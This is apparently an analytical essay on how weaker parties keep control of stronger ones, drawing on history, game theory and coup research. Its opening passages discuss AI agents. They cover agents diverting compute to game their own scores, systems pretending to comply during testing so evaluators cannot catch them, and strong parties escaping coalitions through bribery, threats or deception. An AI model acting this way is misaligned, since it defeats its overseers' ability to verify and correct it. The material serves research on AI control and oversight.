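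Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, drops the assumption that contracts can be enforced. In this model, firms give AI agents computing capacity but cannot control how the agents use it. Each agent cares partly about the firm's profit and partly about a score of its own, such as passing a test without solving the problem the test was meant to measure. It diverts capacity to raising this score until the expected profit lost by diverting a little more would outweigh the gain in score.

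Market prices partly restrain the agents. When they divert a lot of capacity, firms have less use for workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to do more of it. But Pinter assumes that diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's income without affecting the agents' scores. A higher risk makes honest work less rewarding, so agents divert more, which raises the risk again. The same economy can therefore settle into either low or high diversion.

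In this model, if every firm spends more on verification, AI agents do more useful work, wages rise and that work becomes less profitable, which undoes some of the benefit. More verification does not always leave people better off, although a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can. Pinter asked leading AI models to suggest realistic numbers, and their central estimates implied little diversion for now. This is weak evidence, since the paper treats the exercise as exploratory. For prices to restrain an agent, the agent must also care somewhat about the firm's profit, and the owner must know what the agent wants.

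*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) models a case closer to that of a principal who cannot understand what she sees. An evaluator tests an AI system and decides whether to deploy it. The system can comply, defect openly or pretend, which means serving its own goals as far as it can without any risk of detection. The system does better by pretending than by complying, and the evaluator cannot tell the two apart, so a system with bad goals never complies. In the detection condition, *p* is zero for pretence, so no sanction, however severe, can deter it. The model does not determine how much harm a system could do while pretending, which depends on how much the evaluator can recognise.

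It is also unclear what would count as a sanction for an AI system. A dismissed worker loses wages, but an AI system may not want money or mind being shut down. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) points out that a principal who wants to use rewards and punishments has to know what motivates the agent, or assume that it responds as a person would. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes measuring whether an AI agent's behaviour changes when its contract does. It also suggests giving agents a lasting identity, with a memory and a reputation they could lose. This might raise *S*, but a long future and a good memory would also help an agent plan against its principal.

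People can also reduce *G* without knowing the agent's goals by constraining its deployment, as Ngo describes. According to *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026), the principal can control an AI agent's access to tools, computing power, communication channels and outside systems. But an adviser who cannot move his client's money can still mislead her into moving it for him, and the restriction protects her less the more she relies on his judgement.

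## When can many weak parties act together against a strong one?

A client can dismiss her financial adviser alone, but the owners of the block of flats need seven votes to dismiss their manager. Each owner must therefore judge the other owners as well as the manager. Subjects who want to remove a ruler face the same problem. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume found it surprising how easily a few people govern the many, since "Force is always on the side of the governed". He concluded that rulers have only opinion to support them. A Roman emperor could rule his subjects by force, Hume argued, but he needed the willing support of his guards to do it.

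### Why people obey a ruler they could overthrow

Many people obey willingly because they think that government is useful or that their rulers have a right to govern. But Hume also saw how a ruler could last without much support. A tyrant can overpower few people by himself, so those who fear him mostly fear what others will do for him, and they obey because they expect everyone else to.

Suppose that 100 villagers live under a tyrant, and that any 60 of them could drive him out. A villager who joins a successful revolt gains 1, one who joins a failed revolt loses 4, and one who stays at home gets nothing. Joining is worthwhile only if the revolt has at least an 80 per cent chance of success. Each villager therefore does best by joining if they all expect one another to join, and by staying at home if they all expect one another to stay at home. Both outcomes are stable, because nobody can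 do better by changing course alone. Villagers with the same strength and the same hatred of the tyrant may therefore revolt or stay at home, depending on what they expect of one another.

*Missing Discussions* (Gitmez, Robinson and Shadmehr, 2024) models a revolt that costs some citizens more than others. Each citizen revolts if the cost to him is below a certain level. When these costs differ very little, either almost everyone revolts or almost nobody does, so a slight change in how dangerous it is to revolt can turn an obedient country into a rebellious one.

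Knowing that the tyrant is unpopular may not be enough to start a revolt. Each villager may hate the tyrant and know that his neighbours do too, but still worry that they think he is loyal to the tyrant and so won't risk joining him in a revolt. The villagers need *common knowledge*, which means that everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, knows that the others know that he knows it, and so on. If a messenger goes from door to door to say that the revolt starts at noon, each household knows the plan but not whether the messenger reached the others. If the plan is announced in a crowded square, everyone there hears it and sees that the others have heard it too.

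On 21 December 1989, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu spoke at a rally in Bucharest, live on state television. People in the crowd began to jeer, and viewers saw him falter before the broadcast broke off. Romanians already knew how poor they were and how brutal the secret police could be, and now they knew that a great many others had also watched people defy him. He fled the next day, after the army changed sides. Protests had begun in Timișoara several days earlier, so the broadcast was not the only cause, but it shows why rulers work hard to control public gatherings. The law in Saint-Domingue that kept enslaved people with different owners from meeting had the same purpose.

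Even with common knowledge, each villager may hope that the others will take the risk, because those who stay at home will also be free of the tyrant if the revolt succeeds. The example avoids this problem by assuming that people who join gain something extra, such as honour or a share of the tyrant's land.

### How many parties have to join?

Suppose ten parties want to stop a stronger one, and each joins the effort with probability 0.8, whatever the others do. If six are enough, they succeed about 97 per cent of the time. If the strong party grows until they need nine, they succeed about 38 per cent of the time.

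| Parties the coalition needs | Each joins with probability 0.8 | Each joins with probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97% | over 99% |
| 8 | 68% | 99% |
| 9 | 38% | 91% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% |
| 11 | 0% | 0% |

Greater reliability among the weak parties can make up for a lot of growth in the strong one, but only up to a point. If each of ten parties joins with a probability of 0.95, a coalition that needs nine members succeeds about 91 per cent of the time. But if the strong party grows until stopping it takes eleven parties, the ten will fail however reliable they are.

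The strong party can escape control without growing if it makes its opponents less reliable. If it uses bribes, threats or lies to cut each party's reliability from 0.8 to 0.5, a coalition that needs six members will succeed about 38 per cent of the time. The strong party would get the same result by growing until the coalition needed nine members, with reliability still at 0.8. A party that is better at persuasion may find this easier than growing.

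The table also assumes that the parties decide independently, so the real decline may be sharper than it shows. A cautious party might join only if it thinks the chance of success is at least 80 per cent. If the coalition needs six members, the chance that at least five of the other nine will join is about 98 per cent, so the cautious party joins. If it needs nine, the chance that at least eight of the others will join is only about 44 per cent, so the cautious party stays out. If all ten reason this way, the coalition never forms, even though the table gives it a 38 per cent chance of success.

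### Why a medieval ruler cheated merchants one at a time

Merchants in the late Middle Ages took their goods to foreign cities where the ruler had soldiers and they had none. In about 1241, English traders in the Lincolnshire town of Boston attacked some Flemish merchants after a quarrel over a loan, put several of them in the stocks and stole their silver cups. Such incidents hurt rulers too. Edward I complained in 1283 that merchants were avoiding England because their property was not safe there.

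A ruler could promise to protect foreign merchants, but once they arrived he could make money by robbing them or by not paying for their protection. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, argue that merchant guilds made such promises believable. Greif's later book chapter on the model, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, explains why merchants needed an organisation to punish a ruler.

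An invented example shows how the model works. Suppose that *n* merchants visiting a city bring trade worth 200*n* − *n*²/10 pounds a year. Trade is greatest, at £100,000, when 1,000 merchants come. The city takes a 10 per cent toll and spends half of it protecting the merchants, so it keeps £5,000 a year. It saves £5 by withdrawing protection from one merchant. The ruler is impatient and values all future years' income together at one and a half times a single year's income.

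If the ruler cheats a merchant and only that merchant stays away, the ruler loses less than a penny, because the market is full and the other merchants take over almost all of that merchant's business. The ruler gains £5 by cheating him and can do the same to another merchant.

The cheated merchant might warn his friends, but if ten merchants stay away, the ruler's future loss is still only about 75 pence. Greif and colleagues' model allows any fixed number of people to hear about each cheated merchant. The result does not change when the market is large enough, because the loss from each merchant is then so small that a fixed multiple of it is also small.

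If a guild announces an embargo and all 1,000 merchants obey it, the ruler's future loss is £7,500. Even if the guild has only a one in a thousand chance of discovering the abuse, his expected loss is £7.50, which is more than the £5 he would gain. By the detection condition, a sanction this large can deter someone who expects to get away with cheating almost every time.

In general, the ruler keeps his promise to a guild if

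*c* ≤ *γ*(*τ* − *c*),

where *c* is the cost of protection per pound of trade, *τ* is the toll, and *γ* is the value he puts on all future income relative to one year's. He compares the cost of protecting a merchant with the future profit from an average merchant. Without a guild, he compares it with the profit from one extra merchant, which is close to zero when the market is full.

An embargo, however, can tempt merchants to break it. As merchants leave, those who remain become more valuable to the ruler, so he has good reason to treat them honestly. With these numbers, his promise to protect up to 500 merchants would be credible even without a guild. Some merchants may therefore ignore the embargo, confident that the ruler will not cheat them. If 500 do so, the city keeps three-quarters of its trade, and the ruler's future loss falls to £1,875. With one chance in a thousand of discovery,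 his expected loss is less than £2, so cheating becomes profitable again. The guild therefore has to be able to stop its own members from trading during an embargo.

The ruler also benefits from such a guild. When merchants can rely only on their individual value to him, he can attract at most 500 of them and keeps £3,750 a year. With a guild that can punish him, he attracts 1,000 and keeps £5,000. It can therefore make sense for a strong party to help weaker ones organise against it, because more of them will deal with it if they can punish it.

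### What happened when merchants imposed embargoes

Merchants did build the kind of organisation the model requires. In 1261, merchants from Ghent, Ypres and three other towns who bought English wool agreed to boycott anyone in England who cheated one of them and refused to make amends. Each town appointed a man to judge complaints. Many guilds also had a monopoly of retail trade in their home town, so a merchant who broke an embargo risked losing a comfortable income. In 1284, after Norwegians pillaged a German ship, German towns stopped selling food to Norway and posted ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers. The Norwegians went hungry and gave in.

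The most informative case is Bruges, where German merchants obtained trading privileges in 1252. The city often ignored these privileges, and in 1280 the Germans and most of the other foreign merchants moved their business to nearby Aardenburg. They returned two years later under a new agreement. Bruges then respected the rights of the Italians and Spaniards but kept mistreating the Germans.

According to Greif's chapter, the Germans' organisation in Bruges at first had no power over merchants in Germany, who could break an embargo without losing anything. The German towns began to change this in 1284. When Bremen refused to join the embargo against Norway, the other towns shut its merchants out of all German trading offices abroad. From 1307 to 1309, the Germans boycotted Bruges again, this time without help from other nations, and the city honoured its agreements for decades afterwards.

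Relations broke down again around 1350. By then the towns were forming the league known as the Hansa, and in 1358 it threatened to permanently expel any town or merchant that defied its embargo. Bruges tried to divide its opponents by offering privileges to Kampen, a town outside the league, and to Cologne, a member. Kampen accepted but Cologne refused, and Bruges came to terms in 1360.

This is good evidence that organisation mattered, because one city treated well-organised and badly organised merchants differently at the same time. It is not conclusive, since the Germans may also have become more valuable customers between 1280 and 1307. Other cases fit the theory less well. Around 1050, Jewish merchants from North Africa, who had no formal guild, forced the ruler of Sicily to drop an extra tariff by sending their goods to Tunisia for a year. Genoa embargoed the Persian city of Tabriz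 after its ruler seized Genoese goods in 1340. He promised compensation and better treatment, but when the merchants returned, people robbed them and killed many. Genoese trade with North Africa more than doubled after a security agreement in 1161, but Greif's chapter attributes its success to a political alliance. The case therefore shows that merchants valued security, but not that they needed a guild to get it.

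### Were the guilds simply cartels?

Economic historians have more often described merchant guilds as cartels that obtained privileges and kept competitors out to raise their members' profits. On this view, the guilds existed to secure monopolies, and punishing bad rulers was at most a side effect.

Greif replies that a cartel would not explain why powerful rulers gave foreign merchants the right to organise, hold courts and elect their own officials. Cartels also raise prices by restricting trade, whereas trade grew after rulers granted these rights. The reply has some force, but a ruler might also welcome a cartel that paid him well for its privileges, and trade was growing across much of Europe for other reasons. Greif accepts that the Hansa later crushed rival traders to protect its own position. It did so with the same power to exclude people that had let its members act together against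 rulers. Weak parties that organise against a strong one may therefore later use their organisation against parties weaker than themselves.

Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011) make a narrower criticism in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*. They argue that guilds had to be able to restrict their membership but did not need to force members to obey an embargo. If they are right, Greif and colleagues overstate what coordination requires. But the German towns evidently thought enforcement was worth the trouble, since they sent ships to the straits and expelled Bremen.

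### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

Merchants could usually recognise theft, but citizens may disagree about whether their government has broken the rules at all. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) makes this disagreement central to a theory of why some governments respect rights. Officials obey a constitution when it is in their interest, as it is if citizens would act together against a violation. But citizens are in different positions, and a ruler can exploit that.

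Weingast (2005), in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, starts from a society with one sovereign and two citizens. Suppose the citizens are a farmer and a trader, and the sovereign needs the support of at least one of them to be sure of staying in power. He takes 3 from the farmer and gives 1 of it to the trader. A citizen who resists loses 1, and the sovereign has to back down only if both resist. The farmer would lose 4 instead of 3 by resisting alone. If the trader joined him, she would lose 1 and also give up the 1 she received, so she sides with the sovereign. The farmer can foresee this and gives in.

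If the trader thinks further ahead, she may expect to be the next victim, and expect the farmer to help her only if she helps him now. She then has reason to resist. But they must both recognise the same acts as violations. If the sovereign calls the seizure a tax for the defence of the country, the trader may believe it is lawful. A constitution can help by settling such questions in advance, for example by ruling out any tax that parliament has not approved. If the sovereign breaks such a clear rule, each citizen knows that the other will also see it as a violation.

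Weingast applies the theory to England's Glorious Revolution. Charles II had moved against his Whig opponents with the support of the rival Tories. When his brother, James II, began to threaten the Tories too, leading figures from both sides invited the Dutch prince William of Orange to intervene in 1688, and James fled. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 then set out what a monarch could not do, including raising money without Parliament's consent. The rivals united only once both were at risk, as the model predicts. But William brought a large army, so the revolution does not show that agreement among the English would have been enough.

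Clear rules are not enough either. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* describes three conditions that economists think a constitution must meet to be self-enforcing. The limits on the ruler must be public and reasonably clear, the bargain must benefit both the ruler and the citizens, and it must serve every politically important group. Magna Carta, which rebel barons forced on King John in June 1215, allowed a committee of 25 barons to seize his castles if he broke it. But John had agreed to it under duress and saw little benefit in keeping it. He persuaded the pope to annul it that August, and civil war followed.

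Weingast's argument also suggests that a more capable ruler has an advantage. He does not need to hide what he is doing if he can find an act that harms some of his subjects but seems legitimate to the rest.

### Allies who notice too late

A dictator's closest allies are better placed than ordinary citizens to remove him. They know him, command troops or ministries, and can agree on a plan in private. Insiders overthrew more than two-thirds of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008.

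*Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (Svolik 2009) models the struggle between a dictator and his allies. The dictator wants more than his share of power, and the allies try to deter him by threatening a coup. But they cannot always tell whether he is grabbing power. When he replaces a general, he may be building a private power base or just getting rid of a bad general. Because a coup is dangerous, the allies will not attempt one at every suspicion, and each power grab they let pass makes him stronger and a later coup less likely to succeed. Svolik calls a dictatorship "contested" while the allies can still remove the dictator, and "established" once he is too strong for their threat to be credible.

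Suppose that a coup initially has a 90 per cent chance of success, that each power grab by the dictator lowers that chance by five percentage points, and that the allies will not attempt a coup with less than a 75 per cent chance. After four grabs, the chance is 70 per cent and the allies will no longer act. If they would notice each grab 40 per cent of the time and respond at once, the dictator has only a 13 per cent chance of getting through all four. If they would notice only 20 per cent of the time, his chance is 41 per cent. A moderate loss of monitoring can therefore greatly increase the stronger party's chance of escaping control when the weaker party cannot recover the power it has lost.

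Joseph Stalin became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in 1922 and used the post to promote people who depended on him. In 1924, senior party members read a letter in which Lenin advised them to move Stalin to another job, but they let him stay. By the end of the 1930s, he had ordered the execution of most of the Central Committee elected in 1934.

Formal institutions can help allies watch a dictator. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that parties, ruling councils and parliaments can support a power-sharing bargain, but only while the allies could credibly rebel. A dictator may accept such a council for much the same reason that a ruler accepted a guild: people are more willing to support a leader they can punish for breaking his word. However, The Loop's *Dictators beware! Creating nominally democratic institutions won’t prevent your overthrow* reports that ruling parties and legislatures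 reduce the risk of coups that replace one leader with another, but have a negligible effect on coups that change the regime.

Dictators can also use institutions against their allies. Timoneda (2020) describes how a dictator in a crisis brings new people into the ruling coalition, which reduces the plotters' share of power and makes it harder for them to coordinate. The dictator then uses parties and similar bodies to convince the rank and file that he is strong. So a council that meets every week may help his allies control him or help him stay in power, and an observer can't tell which from its outward form.

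### Why states often fail to unite against a rising power

Many scholars of international relations expected, in line with balance-of-power theory, that when one state threatened to dominate the rest, the others would build up their forces and form alliances until they could stop it. Duck of Minerva's *Balancing and the balance of power, part 1* quotes the Italian historian Francesco Guicciardini on a fifteenth-century alliance of this kind. Naples, Milan and Florence joined forces against Venice, which was stronger than any one of them but much weaker than all three together. The alliance did not last. In 1494, the ruler of Milan encouraged the king of France to invade Italy and claim Naples.

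Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, tested the theory on eight cases from outside modern Europe, including ancient Assyria, the rise of Rome and the kingdoms of early China. Again and again, one state came to dominate most of the others. Its rivals sometimes resisted, but not reliably enough to stop it.

Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why states may fail to stop a rising power. A distant state may leave the fighting to the rising power's neighbours, and a neighbour may prefer to submit on mild terms or take a share of the spoils. Rulers are often unsure which of several ambitious states is the real danger, and weakening one may help another. Rulers could copy the rising power's army or tax system, but powerful people at home who would lose from the reform may block it. The rising power can make all these problems worse by offering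 separate deals. The Chinese kingdom of Qin bribed its rivals' officials, broke up their alliances and conquered the last of six major kingdoms in 221 BCE.

Conquest also lowers the remaining parties' chance of success. In the earlier example, ten parties each join with a probability of 0.8 and need six members to succeed. If the strong party absorbed one of them and the remaining nine then needed seven, their chance of success would fall from 97 per cent to 74. If it absorbed another, the remaining eight might all have to join, and their chance would fall to 17 per cent. After a third conquest they could not win. The weaker states would do best to act early, but that is when they have most reason to doubt that they need to. Svolik's allies face the same difficulty with a dictator.

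Other research counts against the idea that states reliably balance. Nexon's *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009) reviewed four books on the subject and concluded that they give strong grounds for rejecting balance as the normal condition of international politics. A letter in *Correspondence* (1995) criticizes the historian Paul Schroeder but credits him with evidence that states generally do not balance.

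Modern Europe is the main exception. No state dominated the whole continent for long, and the coalition that defeated Napoleon in 1814 succeeded after five earlier ones had failed. Scholars disagree about how much of Europe's balance was due to deliberate alliances. Counting the states that achieved dominance may also understate how well coordination works, because a ruler who expects a strong coalition against him may never try to dominate his neighbours, leaving historians no failed attempt to count.

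Unlike most of these states, the German towns could punish a member that let the others down. Cologne turned down Bruges's offer in 1358 under threat of permanent exclusion from the Hansa. A king who stayed neutral while Qin destroyed his neighbours seldom had anything to fear from them.

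## How do governments keep control of armies that could overthrow them?

An army strong enough to protect a government from a rising neighbour is also strong enough to overthrow it. Political scientists call this the *guardianship dilemma*. Costa Rica avoids it by having no army, but most governments think they need one.

Civilian control of armies is a close human parallel to a weaker party controlling a stronger one. Officers command far more force than the ministers who give them orders, and they know much more about war, but they are not generally cleverer.

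### Working and shirking

Samuel Huntington's account of civilian control was long the best known. He argued in 1957 that civilians should leave military matters to professional officers, who would then stay out of politics. Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* summarises Peter Feaver's objection that, by many of Huntington's own indicators, American civilians did not leave military matters to officers during the Cold War, yet they kept control. Feaver's *Armed servants* (2003) therefore treats the government as a principal and the army as its agent.

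In Feaver's terms, officers *work* when they do what civilians want and *shirk* when they follow their own preferences instead. A diligent general can still shirk by exaggerating how many troops an operation would need, leaking his objections to the press, or carrying out an order so slowly that it never takes effect. Feaver also counts ignoring a foolish order as shirking, because he thinks elected civilians have a right to be wrong.

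Civilians can easily see some of this conduct, such as whether a division has moved, but they may not know whether an estimate is honest. If a general who opposes an intervention says it would take 200,000 troops but thinks 50,000 would be enough, only another expert can easily tell that he is exaggerating. Civilians can watch more closely by sending inspectors, demanding reports or asking a rival service for its opinion. The more money and effort this takes, the less of it they do.

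Officers also consider whether civilians will punish the shirking they find. Suppose an officer gains 1 by shirking, and dismissal would undo this gain and cost him a further 4. By the detection condition, he obeys if the chance of dismissal is at least one in five. If civilians notice half of all shirking but dismiss the officer in only a third of the cases they notice, his chance of dismissal is one in six, so he shirks.

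*Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) compares two cases in which the president knew what the general was doing. During the Korean War, Douglas MacArthur publicly challenged Harry Truman's policy of limited war, and Truman dismissed him in 1951 despite a public outcry. Colin Powell helped defeat Bill Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly in the armed forces, and he kept his post. Clinton was a new president with no military record and Powell was a popular general, so punishing Powell would have hurt Clinton politically.

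Feaver's model explains why an officer might fear dismissal, but it assumes that a dismissed officer will leave. MacArthur was commanding an army at war when Truman dismissed him, and the dismissal worked because his subordinates obeyed his successor. A government cannot rely on this sanction if its soldiers might follow the dismissed general.

### Is a stronger army more dangerous?

Most research on the guardianship dilemma assumes that a state facing a greater threat needs a stronger army, which raises the risk of a coup. McMahon and Slantchev dispute this in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015). They argue that a general who seizes power must also face the old ruler's enemies, so a dangerous enemy makes seizing power less attractive.

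In their model, a ruler chooses a general and decides how many resources to give him. The general then decides whether to attempt a coup, and whoever is in charge afterwards has to face the enemy. The general stays loyal if

*bd* ≥ *sd* − *c*,

where *b* is the value of his position under the ruler, on a scale where ruling in person is worth 1, *d* is his chance of defeating the enemy, *s* is the chance that a coup succeeds, and *c* is what a coup costs him.

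McMahon and Slantchev illustrate the model with a general who values holding power at 1. His reward for staying loyal and beating the enemy, *b*, is 0.25, and his loss from staging a coup, *c*, is 0.3. Suppose the army is four times as strong as the ruler's own guards, so that a coup has an 80 per cent chance of success. If the enemy is only as strong as the guards, the general would beat it 80 per cent of the time. A coup is worth 0.34 to him and loyalty 0.20, so he rebels. If the enemy is as strong as the army, he would beat it half the time. A coup is then worth 0.10 and loyalty 0.125, so he stays loyal.

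The table gives the strength of army that the ruler would choose in each case, in multiples of her guards' strength.

| Enemy's strength | Best army if loyalty were certain | Strongest army that stays loyal | What the ruler provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |

A ruler who knows how strong the enemy is can therefore always prevent a coup, though she may have to weaken her army to do it. She faces a harder choice when the general knows more about the enemy than she does. If she expects a strong enemy and provides an army of 4, the general overthrows her if the enemy turns out to be weak. An army of 2.2, sized for a weak enemy, stays loyal against a strong one but loses about two times in three.

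A ruler cannot rely on what her general tells her. *Appendix C* to the paper points out that an army has reason to mislead a ruler who would cut its resources if she knew the truth. Rulers know this, so they may not believe even an honest warning. The appendix adds that a general who is loyal because of the danger from an enemy may turn on the ruler once he has won, so she may want to keep the enemy alive.

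McMahon and Slantchev also conclude that a ruler should appoint the most able general and give him fewer troops if she is worried. This suggests that a weaker party can offset an agent's ability by limiting its resources. But every general in their model knows exactly how strong the enemy is, so ability only makes him better at fighting. In an earlier model by Egorov and Sonin, which McMahon and Slantchev criticise, a more able agent is also better at recognising when betrayal is safe, so the ruler may prefer a less able one.

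The evidence on whether threats make coups less likely is mixed. Studies that McMahon and Slantchev cite find fewer coups during wars, as their model predicts, but that may be because troops at the front are far from the capital. Insurgencies also count as threats in the model, yet VOA's *Coups in Africa* reports that countries fighting them are disproportionately likely to have coups. Malian soldiers overthrew their president in 2012 during a rebellion, which then quickly spread. McMahon and Slantchev could reply that rulers and officers often disagree about how serious an insurgency is, but nobody has measured such disagreements well enough to test this.

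An army can also get rid of a ruler without seizing power. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime and so have little reason to save the ruler from a popular uprising. The Romanian army's change of sides in 1989 fits this argument.

### How often coups succeed

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) provides a widely used list of coups. The list includes illegal, open attempts by soldiers or other insiders to remove a country's leader, but leaves out alleged plots, which governments sometimes invent as an excuse for repression. An attempt counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

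Powell and Thyne's original list contained 457 coup attempts, of which 227 succeeded. According to VOA, there were 492 attempts and 245 successes by October 2023, so about half still succeeded. The totals for Africa in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov 2026) imply 111 successes and 112 failures there by the end of 2025. Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced that substantial revisions would follow.

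Attempts have become rarer. Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* puts them at around a dozen a year in the 1970s and four or five a year since 2010. The success rate has moved up and down. Worldwide, it fell between about 1980 and the end of the century, but 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded. In Africa, which has had more coups than any other region, the figures by decade are:

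| Period | Attempts in Africa | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 1960s | 41 | 25 | 61% |
| 1970s | 42 | 18 | 43% |
| 1980s | 39 | 22 | 56% |
| 1990s | 39 | 16 | 41% |
| 2000s | 22 | 8 | 36% |
| 2010s | 17 | 8 | 47% |
| 2020 to October 2023 | 14 | 9 | 64% |

Plotters choose when to act, so a high success rate does not mean that governments in general are losing control. Powell told VOA that other countries have become less tolerant of coups, so plotters tend to wait until conditions are very bad or they think they can survive the reaction. *Coups and regimes* calculates that there has been roughly one attempt for every 25 years of a country's history since 1950. The success rate leaves out governments that nobody tried to overthrow, which are the best evidence of successful control.

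The same study finds that military regimes account for under 6 per cent of these country-years but more than 22 per cent of coup attempts. Officers who have seized power evidently find it hard to control other officers. *Appendix C* suggests one reason is that a junta can hardly cut the army's budget, since it took power partly to get that money.

### What officers expect of one another

A united army could overthrow almost any government, yet about half of all coup attempts fail. In *Seizing power*, Singh (2014) argues that whether a coup succeeds depends on what soldiers expect other soldiers to do. Singh conducted 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and analysed 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000.

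During a coup attempt, an officer may have political views, but he also wants to be on the winning side and to avoid fighting his comrades. He therefore tends to join whichever side he thinks the others will join. Plotters rush to the television station because they need to persuade everyone that they have already won, which Singh calls "making a fact".

The rank of coup plotters affects how easily they can get the rest of the army to go along. Singh draws on ten coups and coup attempts in Ghana to distinguish those that start at the top, in the middle and at the bottom of the army. Generals can summon other commanders and issue orders in the usual way. Majors and colonels command troops but have no authority over most other units, so they depend on surprise and a convincing broadcast. Privates and sergeants must first mutiny against their own officers.

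Even a coup led by senior officials can fail if they seem unlikely to win. The Soviet plotters of August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, and they detained President Gorbachev. But they left Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, free to denounce them from the top of a tank, and state television showed him doing it. Some units went over to Yeltsin, others refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within three days.

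Singh finds a strong correlation between coup plotters looking certain to win and winning. Part of this may be because plotters who already have wide support find it easier to take and hold a television station. Interviews help to show whether looking certain to win or existing support made the difference, though officers who lost may rather blame a missed broadcast than admit that few people supported them.

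The argument also fills the gap in Feaver's model. Truman could remove MacArthur by order because each officer in Korea expected the others to obey. A government can control a much stronger army this way, but it can also lose control overnight, even if neither side becomes stronger or weaker.

### Rival armed forces

Some rulers do not want to depend on the army's expectations, so they arm a second force outside the army's command, such as a presidential guard or a militia. Political scientists call this *counterbalancing*. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, used data on many countries' security forces and 16 case studies to show that coups against rulers with such forces were less likely to succeed, mainly because some soldiers had a reason to resist. Members of a presidential guard may lose their jobs or their lives if the president falls. If they keep fighting, other officers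 cannot assume that the coup has succeeded.

Counterbalancing does not reliably stop officers from attempting coups. Hamilton College's *De Bruin Presents on Coups and Civil War* describes an earlier paper that found it often provokes the coups it is supposed to prevent, and *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (De Bruin 2020) attributes this to resentment in the regular army. Counterbalancing therefore makes a ruler safer only if it cuts the success rate of coups by a larger factor than it raises the number of attempts. Suppose a ruler has a 4 per cent chance of facing an attempt each year, and half of all attempts succeed. His yearly risk of losing power is 2 per cent. If a rival force halves the plotters' chance of success and the number of attempts stays the same, the risk falls to 1 per cent. If resentment also doubles the number of attempts, the risk returns to 2 per cent and he faces more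 fighting.

The ruler also has to control the new force. In Niger, the presidential guard detained President Mohamed Bazoum in July 2023, and its commander, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, took his place. When other soldiers rebelled against Tchiani in August 2026, the guard saved him. *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026) reports that the guard pushed the rebels back from the palace and, with Russian help, retook an air base.

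Sudan's president Omar al-Bashir built up a paramilitary force partly to protect himself against the army, but in 2019 the force's leader joined the generals who removed Bashir from power. The two forces then shared power uneasily until April 2023, when fighting between them started a civil war.

### The slave soldiers who took Egypt

In the 1240s, the Egyptian sultan al-Salih Ayyub tried to create soldiers who would never betray him. Most of his troops had deserted him during a power struggle with his relatives, but his slave soldiers, called *mamluks* from the Arabic for "owned", had stayed. He bought many more, mainly Kipchak Turkish boys from the steppe north of the Black Sea, where the Mongol invasions had filled the slave markets.

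The boys arrived in Egypt with no relatives or allies there. They lived together in barracks on an island in the Nile, converted to Islam and trained for years as cavalrymen. The sultan then freed them, paid them and promoted the best, so they owed him their careers. His elite regiment, the Bahriyya, had about a thousand men.

The Bahriyya were loyal to al-Salih for as long as he lived. In June 1249, Louis IX of France landed in Egypt with a crusading army, and in November al-Salih died of an illness. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, kept his death secret while his son Turanshah travelled from what is now south-eastern Turkey. In February 1250, the Bahriyya trapped and destroyed the crusaders' advance guard in the streets of Mansura. In April, the Egyptians captured Louis.

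Turanshah had brought his own followers and gave them posts that his father's men expected. Chroniclers say that when he was drunk he cut the tops off candles with his sword, promising to do the same to the Bahriyya. They killed him in early May, less than a month after Louis's capture. The mamluks put Shajar al-Durr on the throne, then replaced her with one of their own commanders, Aybak, whom she married. Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517, and they kept buying boys to fill their ranks.

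Al-Salih had chosen these soldiers himself, supervised their upbringing and made them dependent on him. But they were loyal to him and to the comrades they had grown up with, and that loyalty did not pass to his son Turanshah when he inherited the army. Turanshah then gave them a reason to strike by trying to promote a rival group, much as De Bruin would expect.

The timing fits McMahon and Slantchev's model, since the Bahriyya killed Turanshah after they had beaten the enemy. Something similar happened in 1260, when the mamluk sultan Qutuz defeated the Mongols in Palestine and his own officers murdered him on the way home. Neither case is a clean test of the model. The crusaders still held the port of Damietta when Turanshah died, and his threats might have provoked the Bahriyya at any time.

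### Why control lasts in some countries

Monitoring and divided command can explain why a coup fails or why an officer does not risk one, but in many countries officers do not seem to be looking for an opportunity. Feaver and Kohn observe in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States* (2021) that senior American officers support civilian control but have thought little about how it works. People who obey out of conviction or habit may never calculate their chances of getting caught. *Principled Agents* (2017) therefore adds the culture of the armed services to Feaver's model.

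It is hard to tell how much these shared values contribute, because a loyal officer behaves the same way as one who is deterred from rebelling. The Mamluks show that upbringing can produce intense loyalty, but also that it matters whom or what soldiers are loyal to. Al-Salih's men were loyal to him personally, which gave them no reason to serve his son, whereas officers who are loyal to a constitution have a reason to serve even a president they dislike.

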